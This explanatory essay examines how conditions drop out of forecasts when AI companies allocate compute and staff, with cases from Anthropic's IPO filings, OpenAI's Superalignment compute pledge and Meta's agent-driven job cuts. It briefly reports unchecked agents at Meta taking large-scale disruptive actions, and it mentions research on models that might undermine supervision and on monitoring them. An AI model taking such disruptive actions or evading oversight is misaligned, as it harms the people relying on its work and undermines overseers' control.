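# How forecasts of AI capability and safety lose their conditions when compute, staff and money are allocated

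## Conditional forecasts and how AI companies divide their resources

A conditional forecast is a prediction that a result will follow if certain stated conditions hold. Companies that build large AI models rely on such forecasts because they commit resources long before they see results. They order computer capacity years ahead of delivery, hire people to work on problems nobody has solved, and start training runs whose outcome they can only estimate. Somebody proposes the work and attaches a prediction to it, along the lines of "with this much compute, and two more years of progress at the present rate, we will have a system that can do X". Somebody else decides whether to pay. (Compute means the processor time available for training models, for experiments and for serving users.)

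Some of these predictions are capability forecasts, about what an AI system will be able to do or what its use will yield. Others are safety forecasts, which are predictions that people will understand or contain a risk by a certain date or level of capability. Either kind can lose its conditions before it reaches the person who spends the money, and the number then means something different.

### What happens to the number

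A plain forecast gives the probability of a result. A conditional forecast gives the probability of the result in those cases where the condition holds. Getting from one to the other takes two more numbers:

P(result) = P(condition) × P(result given condition) + P(no condition) × P(result without it)

Suppose a team gives itself a 70% chance of success if four independent conditions hold, each of which is 80% likely. The chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the chance that they all hold and the team succeeds is 0.41 × 0.70, or about 29%.

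In the other 59% of cases at least one condition fails, and the team hasn't said what happens then. If the team always fails in those cases, its overall chance of success is 29%. If it still succeeds in one in five of them, the total rises to about 40%. The total reaches 70% only if the team is just as likely to succeed when a condition fails, so anyone who repeats "70%" without the conditions is claiming, probably without noticing, that the conditions make no difference. This mistake is easy to make because each of the four conditions, considered alone, looked likely to hold.

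The 41% assumes that the four conditions are independent, which is doubtful inside a single company. Suppose that money and chips are plentiful in three years out of four, and that each condition holds 95% of the time in those good years but only 35% of the time in bad ones. Each condition is still 80% likely overall, but the chance that all four hold rises to 61%, and the route contributes 43%. If the conditions always hold or fail together, that chance is 80% and the route contributes 56%. This correlation helps the one team but hurts the company, because a bad year then makes several teams' plans fail at once.

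Conditions can also conflict, for example when two of them require the same chips. In the worst case, no two of the four failures occur together, so each rules out a different 20% of cases and all four conditions hold in only the remaining 20%. The route then contributes 14%. The same four estimates of 80% are therefore compatible with any contribution from 14% to 56%, and an executive who has only the estimates can't tell where in that range it falls.

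An executive who controls a condition also needs the last term of the formula, the chance of success without it. Imagine one team with a 70% chance if it gets more chips and 60% if it doesn't, and another with 30% and 5%. The chips add ten points for the first team and twenty-five for the second, yet "70%" beats "30%" in any meeting where nobody asks about the alternative. (Whether the extra points justify the chips depends on what each result is worth.)

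### Four kinds of condition

The conditions attached to forecasts differ in who, if anyone, can make them true. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed publicly for a stock-market listing in October 2026, and its prospectus contains some unusually concrete examples.

Some forecasts depend on the team getting the compute, people or money it asked for. Someone inside the company can make this condition true, and that person may also be reading the forecast.

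Some forecasts are conditional on technical trends continuing, such as models improving with scale or getting cheaper to run. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic told investors that its Opus 5.5 model cut costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A plan that needs another cut of that size depends on the trend continuing. Managers can monitor the trend, but they can't order it to continue.

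Some conditions are outside events, such as a supplier delivering, a regulator approving or a competitor holding back. For example, Anthropic has a contract worth about $41.3 billion with Lambda, which rents out Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware reports that either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda fails to secure the lease on a facility in time.

Whether a forecast comes true can depend on how its author defines success. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion over the first nine months of 2026, but an operating profit of $4.08 billion on an adjusted measure that leaves out items such as pay in shares. The forecast "Anthropic will make an operating profit" would have been right only on the adjusted measure. Definitions matter in safety rules too. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss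 on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a warning that the company "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published framework for managing the risks of its models. The threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", so when the extra safety rules begin to apply depends on how much acceleration counts as dramatic.

### Why the loss differs for capability and safety

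When a capability forecast loses its conditions, the result is usually wasted resources. Anthropic has agreed to pay Google at least $114.5 billion for computing between April 2026 and July 2033, and according to Tom's Hardware it owes that minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. It would therefore still have to pay if the expected demand didn't appear. Guessing too low also costs money, because a company that runs short of compute has to rent more at short notice. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic went from an operating profit to a loss of $567 million. Rijo reports that the company attributed this mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, at prices well above those of its multi-year contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme.

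These sums are enormous, but they appear in the accounts within months. When a safety forecast loses its conditions, a risk can be left uncovered, and nobody may find out until the harm occurs. Suppose the team with the 70% forecast had to have a safeguard ready by a given date. Executives who heard only that figure would think there was a 30% chance that the safeguard would be missing. If there is no other way to produce the safeguard, the chance is 71%. Meanwhile, other teams have built and perhaps released systems that depend on it, so the loss can far exceed the safety team's budget and fall on people outside the company.

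A capability forecast that turns out too low can also leave a risk uncovered if the company timed its safeguards to that forecast. The safety forecast "We will have the protection before we have the capability" has a capability forecast among its conditions.

### What competes for compute and staff

Large training runs produce the models that a company releases. Experiments, mostly smaller, test ideas before the company commits a large run to them. Inference, which means running finished models to answer users' requests, brings in the revenue. Safety work includes testing models for dangerous behaviour and researching how to control them. It uses the same chips and often requires people with the same skills.

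Anthropic manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to its prospectus as quoted by Tom's Hardware, and doesn't disclose how it decides the split. It also reports that customer demand has consistently exceeded the compute available, so chips given to one use are unavailable for another. Two teams may each make a reasonable forecast that depends on getting the chips, even though the company can't supply both. A promise of chips may not hold for long if the company revisits allocations often, as OpenAI has done with quarterly compute budgets.

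The best public estimates of the split concern OpenAI and Anthropic. Those for OpenAI come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Press reports put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute with its cost spread over several years. From these figures, Epoch AI estimated that the company used about $5 billion of research and development compute that year. It calculated that about $500 million of this, roughly 10%, went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5, and that the rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and similar work. By 2025, OpenAI was dividing its compute roughly evenly between research and development and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

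| Company and period | Research and development | Serving users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | $1.8 billion | Epoch AI, from press reports |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Roughly half | Roughly half | Epoch AI, from reported figures |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At least $1.20 billion of $2.33 billion | $1.02 billion | Tom's Hardware, from the prospectus |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.93 billion of $8.95 billion | $2.38 billion | Tom's Hardware, from the prospectus |

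OpenAI shifted towards serving users, while at Anthropic the share for paying customers fell from 44% to 27% even as revenue grew fourteenfold. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's research figure includes its own staff's use of Claude and is partly an estimate by Tom's Hardware, which had to guess how much went on free public access. A shortage of chips may also have held the serving figure down.

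The final training run took a small part of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so most of the competition for chips was over work that outsiders rarely hear about. The table has no separate category for safety. Safety research is presumably counted under research and development, and some protective measures, such as filters on live traffic, under serving. Nobody can tell from these figures whether a safety team got the compute that its forecast assumed.

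Josh You calculates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. With growth this fast, promising a team a fixed share of compute is very different, after a year or two, from promising it a fixed number of chips. Staff grew more slowly, by about 170% in a year to about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Compute made up more than half of operating expenses over the first nine months of 2026, so Anthropic spent less on wages than on compute, though experienced researchers may still be the scarcer resource.

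### Three questions and the records that might answer them

When a forecast has gone wrong, it is worth asking whether its condition was stated, whether the condition reached whoever allocated the resources, and whose job it was to make it true.

The Lambda contract does well on all three. The condition is in writing, both parties signed it, Lambda is responsible for securing the lease, and each side knows what it may do if Lambda fails to. Forecasts inside a company are seldom this structured, and the ways they fail are easy to confuse. A condition is forgotten if it gets lost as people pass the forecast along, withheld if someone knows of it but keeps it from the decision-maker, and ignored if the decision-maker knows of it and goes ahead anyway. If every condition held and the predicted result still didn't happen, the forecast may have been wrong, but one miss is weak evidence of that,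 since a sound 70% forecast misses three times in ten.

If a forecast depends on a team getting a certain allocation of chips, an executive can be responsible for providing it. Nobody can be responsible for a trend continuing, but a company can assign someone to watch the trend and raise the alarm when it changes.

AI companies rarely publish their internal planning papers. Securities filings are the strongest alternative source on sums of money and contracts, because a company faces legal liability for what it tells investors, but they are still drafts by an interested party. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notices that the American securities regulator has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus and that its contents may change. In late September, Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* put the company's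 planned spending on cloud, computing and infrastructure at $518 billion. By early November, Anthropic was reporting commitments of $895.4 billion, though it had signed new deals in between and the two totals may not count the same things.

Conditions are also easily lost when totals like these are reported publicly. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* notes that some of the agreements are conditional and that Anthropic may end up spending less. Willison (2026) quotes a May 2026 filing by SpaceX, which rents computing capacity to Anthropic. Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or roughly $45 billion in total, but either party could leave on 90 days' notice. The $45 billion is therefore a forecast that assumes neither party leaves early.

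Press reports of leaked documents cover matters that filings leave out, but less precisely. In December 2025, according to Epoch AI, the news site The Information reported "optimistic" projections by Anthropic of $4.5 billion in revenue for that year and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. The prospectus later showed revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and, according to Reuters, an operating loss of more than $8 billion. The revenue projection was close. The gap between the two loss figures overstates the projection's error, because they measure different things. Estimates by outsiders are most useful when they come with a range. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind was using compute equivalent to 1.0 to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. That range is wide largely because Google doesn't make clear how much of its compute goes to DeepMind.

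Company announcements and published policies are good evidence of what a company promised and which conditions it was willing to state in public. Former employees can sometimes say what happened inside, but they saw only part of it and may resent the company or feel loyal to it. Whether a condition reached the person who decided is usually hardest to establish. Without a memo or a witness, it can only be inferred from what that person said and did afterwards.

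## OpenAI's promise of compute for its Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new research team with four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI systems much smarter than humans to do what humans intend. This well-known safety forecast included its main condition in the opening paragraph, which said the company was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. The announcement was on OpenAI's website, where the people who controlled the company's chips could read the condition.

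### A goal with several conditions

OpenAI called the target "an incredibly ambitious goal" and said it was "not guaranteed to succeed", but was optimistic that "a focused, concerted effort can solve this problem". It gave no probability of success. This optimistic forecast was conditional on the effort, which meant the new team, good recruits and the promised 20% of compute.

The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good as a human at alignment research, and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up the work. Because that system would itself have to be trustworthy, researchers would develop training methods in which AI helps people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone, and would study how models trained on tasks people can check behave on tasks they can't. They would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious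 processes inside the model. To test the whole procedure, they would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether their techniques detected them.

Any part of the plan could fail however many chips the team had. In its footnotes, OpenAI said that two of its assumptions might break down: that models would generalise well once in use, and that they would be unable to detect and undermine supervision during training. It also set a demanding standard, under which "solving" the problem includes convincing the machine-learning and safety community of the solution. Compute was the one condition OpenAI could meet by deciding to. OpenAI didn't say how far a team with less compute might get, so nobody could work out how much a shortfall would hinder the work.

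### What 20% could mean

Further down the announcement, OpenAI repeated the pledge as "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". "Secured to date" limits the pledge to a share of what the company had in July 2023, so later purchases would not increase it. But "secured" could cover only the chips already running, or also those on order, and "compute" could mean a set of machines or a quantity of processor time. With a fifth of the machines for four years, the team would get a fifth of the total output every year. With a fifth of a fixed quantity of processor time, spread evenly over four years, it would get only a twentieth of that quantity each year.

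The team itself didn't know what the 20% meant. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) drew on half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, one of whom told him that OpenAI had never set clear metrics for calculating the figure. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the commitment in the fourth.

These readings differ greatly once the company's use of compute grows. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute in July 2023, used 100 units in the first year, and then tripled its use every year, to 300, 900 and 2,700 units.

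| Reading of the pledge | Units over four years | Share of year 1 use | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 100 units, spread evenly | 20 | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| The same fifth, with 2 units a year at first and 14 in the last year | 20 | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| A fifth of the 100 units again every year | 80 | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| A fifth of everything OpenAI uses | 800 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

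The tripling is only an assumption, and without any growth the evenly spread pledge would stay at 5% a year. With tripling, the largest reading is forty times the smallest. OpenAI never promised the largest one, which requires leaving out the words "secured to date", but people left them out almost immediately. Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN 14* described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". The South China Morning Post wrote of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which makes the four years the period for acquiring the compute instead of using it. Even Jan Leike, who co-led the team, posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), which kept the original wording elsewhere.

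The plan called for vast amounts of compute only once an automated researcher existed, which is a reasonable technical argument for delivering most of it late. But 14 units in the last year would be about 0.5% of what the company was then using, which is not a vast amount. The team also needed enough compute in the early years to build the automated researcher.

The announcement is clearer about who would receive the compute than later arguments about it suggest. OpenAI dedicated the 20% to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the new team its "chief basic research bet", and expected "many teams to contribute". So it didn't promise the whole amount to one team, though the opening paragraph could easily give that impression. OpenAI also said the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of current models and on problems such as misuse and bias.

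### Sixteen budget rounds

Kahn reports that OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter. A four-year pledge therefore had to be upheld through sixteen rounds of budgeting, each with its own urgent claims. Between rounds, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects. Kahn's sources said that leadership routinely turned down the Superalignment team's flex requests, although the team never came close to receiving the promised 20% of compute. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

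Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the team's other co-leader, wrote the announcement. They would receive the compute it promised, but it named nobody who had to provide it. Sutskever was a co-founder of OpenAI, its chief scientist and a board member, and according to Kahn's sources he was the only person on the team with enough political capital to win arguments about its compute allocation. In November 2023 he voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. When Altman returned, Sutskever left the board and never came back to work.

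Five sources told Kahn that the shortage got worse after this. Their account supports Leike's, who wrote on resigning in May 2024 that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Another source said the problems had plagued the team from the beginning. Both versions could be partly right, since a shortage can only get worse if it already exists, but they suggest different causes. If the supply was tolerable until November, the forecast had an unwritten condition that Sutskever would keep his influence. If it was bad from July, even a co-founder on the board couldn't get the team the compute it had been promised.

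Four people who worked on the Superalignment team or closely with it estimated that it actually received between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's compute, according to an April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI #16*. A researcher on the team added that most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". Older chips do less work in an hour, so if the estimate is based on chips or hours, the team's share of useful computation was even smaller. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputed.

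Leike complained to Murati. She reportedly told him to stop pressing the point, because the commitment had never been realistic.

If that is what she said, the executives remembered the condition, but it is less clear when they gave up on it. They may have thought it unrealistic in July 2023, in which case they withheld that view from the team, its recruits and the public. Or they may have reached that conclusion later, as other demands for chips grew, and knowingly ignored the pledge. One secondhand remark isn't enough to tell which. The promise was useful to OpenAI either way. Leike told The New Yorker that it was "a pretty effective retention tool", and the announcement also served as a job advertisement. According to the same article, Altman had talked about endowing a prize for alignment research before settling on an in-house team. OpenAI would have found it much harder to take back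 the money for an endowed prize at the next quarterly meeting.

This evidence comes mostly from one side. Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company, but people close to a team that lost a fight over chips may also feel aggrieved. Some of them may have later spoken to The New Yorker, so the two articles' sources can't be counted as ten independent sources. The New Yorker was investigating whether Altman could be trusted (Semafor, *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness*, 2026), and thezvi found the investigation mostly fair but inclined to make things look suspicious. Still, Leike complained under his own name, and all of Kahn's sources agreed that the team received nothing close to 20%, though the exact share is much less certain.

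Even 1% or 2% of OpenAI's compute was worth a lot of money. According to figures Epoch AI collected, OpenAI spent around $6.8 billion on compute for research and for serving users in 2024. One or two per cent of that is $70 million to $140 million, or roughly $3 million to $5 million for each of the team's 25 or so members. This estimate is probably too high, since the team's chips were old and OpenAI was spending less in 2023. An executive with many requests to weigh might still have thought the share generous. But some experiments are impossible below a certain size, and one source told Kahn that the lack of compute had stymied the team's more ambitious ideas.

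Researchers outside safety also lost out. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) describes researchers applying to top executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said those who didn't work on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, often got nothing or too little to validate their research. The teams behind Sora and DALL-E, OpenAI's video and image generators, felt neglected too. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT, after Google released a model that beat OpenAI's on independent tests.

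Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this account and said that long-term, foundational research still took up most of OpenAI's compute and investment. That is hard to reconcile with the roughly even split between research and serving users that Epoch AI reported for 2025, unless nearly all the research counts as long-term and foundational or the split had since changed. If the newspaper's sources are right, executives were favouring whatever improved the main product. That preference would be enough to explain why OpenAI refused the Superalignment team's requests for compute, without any particular hostility to safety.

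### The end of the team

Kahn notes that the team did release a paper in December 2023, on experiments in which a less powerful AI model successfully controlled a more powerful one. The weaker model stood in for human supervisors, who would one day have to oversee systems smarter than themselves, so the work addressed a central part of the 2023 plan.

OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and then Leike had left, and told its remaining members that it was reassigning them. According to Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, the company said it was moving these researchers into its broader research arm so that they would no longer work apart from everyone else. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn read this as putting much more emphasis on testing models under development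 than on theoretical ways of making future ones safe. That approach is defensible, since testing real systems can expose problems that theory misses, but it differs from the programme to which OpenAI had pledged the compute.

The four-year forecast thus lost its main condition within a year. If nobody has solved superintelligence alignment by July 2027, that won't show that the original plan would have failed with the promised compute. (The same doubt hangs over fusion research, where funders also withheld money that a timetable assumed.)

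### How the pledge became company-wide

In the 2024 *Letter to OpenAI*, a group of U.S. senators asked what OpenAI was doing to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". Their question omitted the pledge's words "secured to date" and referred to AI safety in general instead of superintelligence alignment. They asked for the actual percentage only if OpenAI was not honouring the pledge, which made it easy for OpenAI to avoid giving a figure.

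OpenAI replied that it was. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that the company had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it "had secured" to AI safety over a multi-year period, and that it had always intended this for safety efforts across the company. The words "had secured" partly preserved the original limit to compute OpenAI already had. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) left out that limit and reported a promise of "20% of its computing resources". Altman also left it out in a post that NDTV reproduced, writing that "as we said last july", OpenAI would give at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work "across the entire company".

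OpenAI hadn't said that the previous July. It had dedicated the compute to superintelligence alignment and described its other safety work as separate, although it had expected many teams to contribute.

The wider reading makes the pledge very easy to keep. In the illustration above, the whole commitment is 20 units and OpenAI uses 2,700 units in the fourth year, so it could meet the commitment by using 0.74% of that year's compute for safety of any kind. A real example of such use came in August 2026, when OpenAI paused some training and introduced new monitoring of its most capable models. Constantin (2026) reported how much compute the monitoring added in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

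This is a different 20%. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the overhead applies only to the computation that OpenAI monitors and varies with the workload. It isn't a share of the company's chips or budget, although according to Xataka's own headline, AI companies devote 20% of their resources to alignment. If OpenAI monitored half of its computation, the overhead would be about 9% of the new total. If the 20% did apply to the whole company, then with the growth assumed above, one month of it would cover the entire 2023 pledge.

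OpenAI may therefore be right that it is upholding its commitment. Monitoring is useful and may prevent serious harm. But the 2023 forecast depended on compute for research into an unsolved problem, and OpenAI could keep the company-wide version of its promise without providing any compute for that research.

### What witnesses told the court in 2026

Several of the people involved testified in the spring of 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI and its leaders of betraying the company's non-profit mission. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026), so a safety team's compute budget was at most a side issue. Press accounts of the testimony cover the closure of safety teams and the honesty of executives, but not the promised 20% of compute.

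Sutskever testified that the Superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he also told the court Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including creating safe artificial general intelligence. Sutskever had led the team and helped to remove Altman, so he was hardly a neutral witness on either point.

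According to an account of the trial on SarkariForms, OpenAI eliminated both of its long-term safety teams, and Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified that about half of her team left the company instead of taking other jobs there. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Campbell also conceded, under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI.

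Murati's recorded testimony bears most closely on the disputed promise. She complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The article doesn't connect her remark to compute, though it would fit a company that told its researchers to expect 20% while its executives thought the figure unrealistic. Murati also took part in refusing the team's requests.

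Altman argued in his defence that becoming a for-profit company was the only way to raise enough money for safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). More money buys more chips, but a safety team benefits only if it gets some of them, and a pledge fixed at the level of July 2023 doesn't grow with the company. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal. The verdict concerned Musk's own claims, so it doesn't settle whether OpenAI kept its promise to the team.

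### The automated researcher three years on

OpenAI has continued to pursue the technical idea behind the forecast since the team ended. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company said that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that such a system could also be "an automated safety or alignment researcher". In the 2023 plan, building the automated researcher was only the first stage, and OpenAI meant to have solved the core technical problems within four years, by July 2027. March 2028 is eight months after that deadline.

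By its own measurements, OpenAI has reached an intermediate goal, an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and judge the results.

A later instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. The rates varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models.

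These are big improvements in seven months, and they make the 2023 idea of automating research look much less far-fetched. But they are the company's own estimates, and they cover AI research in general. Much of that work gives fairly quick feedback, since researchers can see whether their code runs. The hardest part of the Superalignment plan was judging work that people can't evaluate themselves, and a system could do very well on OpenAI's tasks without helping with that.

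Teams that use the agents still need compute. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices. At that rate, a team of 25 would use about $15 million worth in a working year. In a survey, the median OpenAI researcher said they would trade 30% of their team's compute to keep the best coding agents for three months. A safety team now has to compete for agent time as well as for chips to run its experiments.

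The workweeks OpenAI recorded for safety and alignment research rose by 77% between January and September 2026, through new hires and transfers. Growth picked up after July, when the company was responding to an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Workweeks measure people's time, so the increase doesn't show how much compute those researchers received.

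## Meta's 2026 job cuts and other staffing plans based on expected AI productivity

In 2026, Meta made staffing plans that depended on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) becoming good enough within months to take over work that employees were doing. Meta's executives couldn't make that happen just by deciding to, whereas OpenAI's executives could have given the Superalignment team its compute that way.

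### From the January retreat to the July town hall

Meta hasn't published its planning documents, but a Reuters reporter saw some of them. Paul (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, drew on scores of internal documents, posts and recordings, and on conversations with more than 20 people who knew the company's workings. She reports that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and his senior team conceived Project OT (Organization Transformation) at their annual retreat in January. Under the plan, agents would do much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller, "talent-dense" groups of people would oversee the agents.

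In July 2025, one product team began a small trial of the idea. It set up five "pods", each with two or three engineers and a designer, and replaced six-month planning cycles with four-week sprints. By October, a member of that team had written a guide for the rest of the company. A trial with at most 20 people can show that pods build prototypes quickly, but it provides little evidence of how they would run services with billions of users.

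For Project OT, Meta asked some teams to work through scenarios, the most drastic of which shrank a team by up to 60%. One human-resources executive projected that the layoffs would match or exceed Meta's cuts of around 25% three years earlier. The new layoffs would come in two waves, in May and November. Zuckerberg later told staff that in January and February his "top people" had worried that Meta wouldn't adapt fast enough. Executives were also "super optimistic" about tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to The Straits Times' *Meta’s Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* (2026).

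Meta's infrastructure teams reported signs of unreliability in March, and an internal post in April complained that unchecked agents were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (2026). On the night of 19 May, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November wave of cuts. The next day Meta laid off about 8,000 people, or 10% of its staff, and that week it moved about 7,000 others into AI work. Paul couldn't establish why Zuckerberg changed course, but any of three reasons might have been enough: employees were in open revolt, internal data suggested that the agents weren't delivering the hoped-for gains, and some investors doubted the company's spending on AI.

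In June, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220% in a year, while changes that reached users as new or improved features had risen 36%. The Next Web also reported that major technical and security incidents rose 40% and the time people spent dealing with them rose 70%.

At a town hall on 2 July, Zuckerberg said agent development "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected" over the previous four months, and that the bets on the new structure "haven't come to fruition yet". He expected more significant benefits within three to six months.

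### What Meta has reported since

That forecast covers the period from early October 2026 to early January 2027. Zuckerberg didn't say how to recognise the benefits, and IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Admits Meta's AI Development 'Hasn't Accelerated' Despite Billions Invested* (2026) notes that he named no products that would deliver them.

On 21 October, Meta (2026) published its third-quarter results, in which Zuckerberg said "Our investments are paying off" and "we're seeing velocity across the board". The highlights of the release give figures for revenue, advertising and headcount, but none for features shipped or work done by agents that could be compared with Bosworth's 220% and 36%.

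Meta's revenue per employee rose by about 48% from a year earlier, as revenue rose 26% and headcount fell 15%, but this does not show that the forecast was right. Meta also showed 10% more advertisements at a 14% higher average price, which together account for almost all of the extra revenue. AI may well have helped to choose those advertisements, but that is a different use of AI from having agents do employees' work, and it would have raised revenue per employee without Project OT.

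Costs grew faster than revenue. Excluding a $9.89 billion legal charge, costs rose 36% and operating income rose 11%. Headcount fell from 75,472 at the end of June to 66,775 at the end of September, but the June figure still included about 8,000 people who were leaving under the May cut, so Meta seems to have made few further reductions over the summer.

### How doubled coding speed becomes a 25% gain

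Code can multiply without products following at the same rate because writing it is only part of the job. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 40 go on coding and 60 on deciding what to build, reviewing it, testing it and releasing it. If an agent doubles the speed of coding, the coding takes 20 hours and the project takes 80. The whole project goes 1.25 times faster. Computer scientists know the general rule as Amdahl's law:

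overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

p is the share of the work that speeds up, and s is the factor by which it speeds up. If coding is 40% of the work, making it instant still leaves the other 60%, so the project can go at most 1.67 times as fast.

"Twice as fast" is therefore true only for coding. A manager who hears the figure without that condition might halve the team, when the same work would allow a cut of 20%. A 60% cut would require everyone who stayed to do 2.5 times as much, which no coding tool could achieve if coding were 40% of the job. (Meta's scenarios included moving people to other work, and a company can also decide to do less, so a 60% reduction doesn't have to mean 60% less labour for the same output.)

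Meta's numbers fit the rule well. If the 220% rise in code changes means that coding went 3.2 times faster, and coding was 40% of the work, the work as a whole should have gone 1.38 times faster. The measured number of features rose by a factor of 1.36. The close match is partly luck, because a count of code changes doesn't measure speed and the 40% is only an example.

The rule also treats the other 60 hours as fixed. If reviewing more code and fixing more faults raises them to 80, the project takes 100 hours again. Meta's extra incidents suggest that some of the saved time went to this extra work.

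### A company that reached its target

Another company did double its engineers' measured output, over a longer period and without replacing them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software business whose chief technology officer set a "2×" target in June 2025, which required engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the product.

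The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They measured how much each developer's output changed after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed. With a simple before-and-after comparison, they would have attributed to AI the effects of everything else that changed in those years.

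Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09, but did not double until the tenth month. The main estimate of AI's contribution, which excludes company-wide effects in each month, is a factor of 1.46. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by only about 12%, and the rest of the increase came as people used the tools more. In a separate month-by-month comparison, the increase was a factor of 1.51 after three months and 1.99 after nine.

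The direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the most productive ones may have used them more. Two other statistical methods gave gains of only about 14% and 18%, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. They found little sign that developers gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines.

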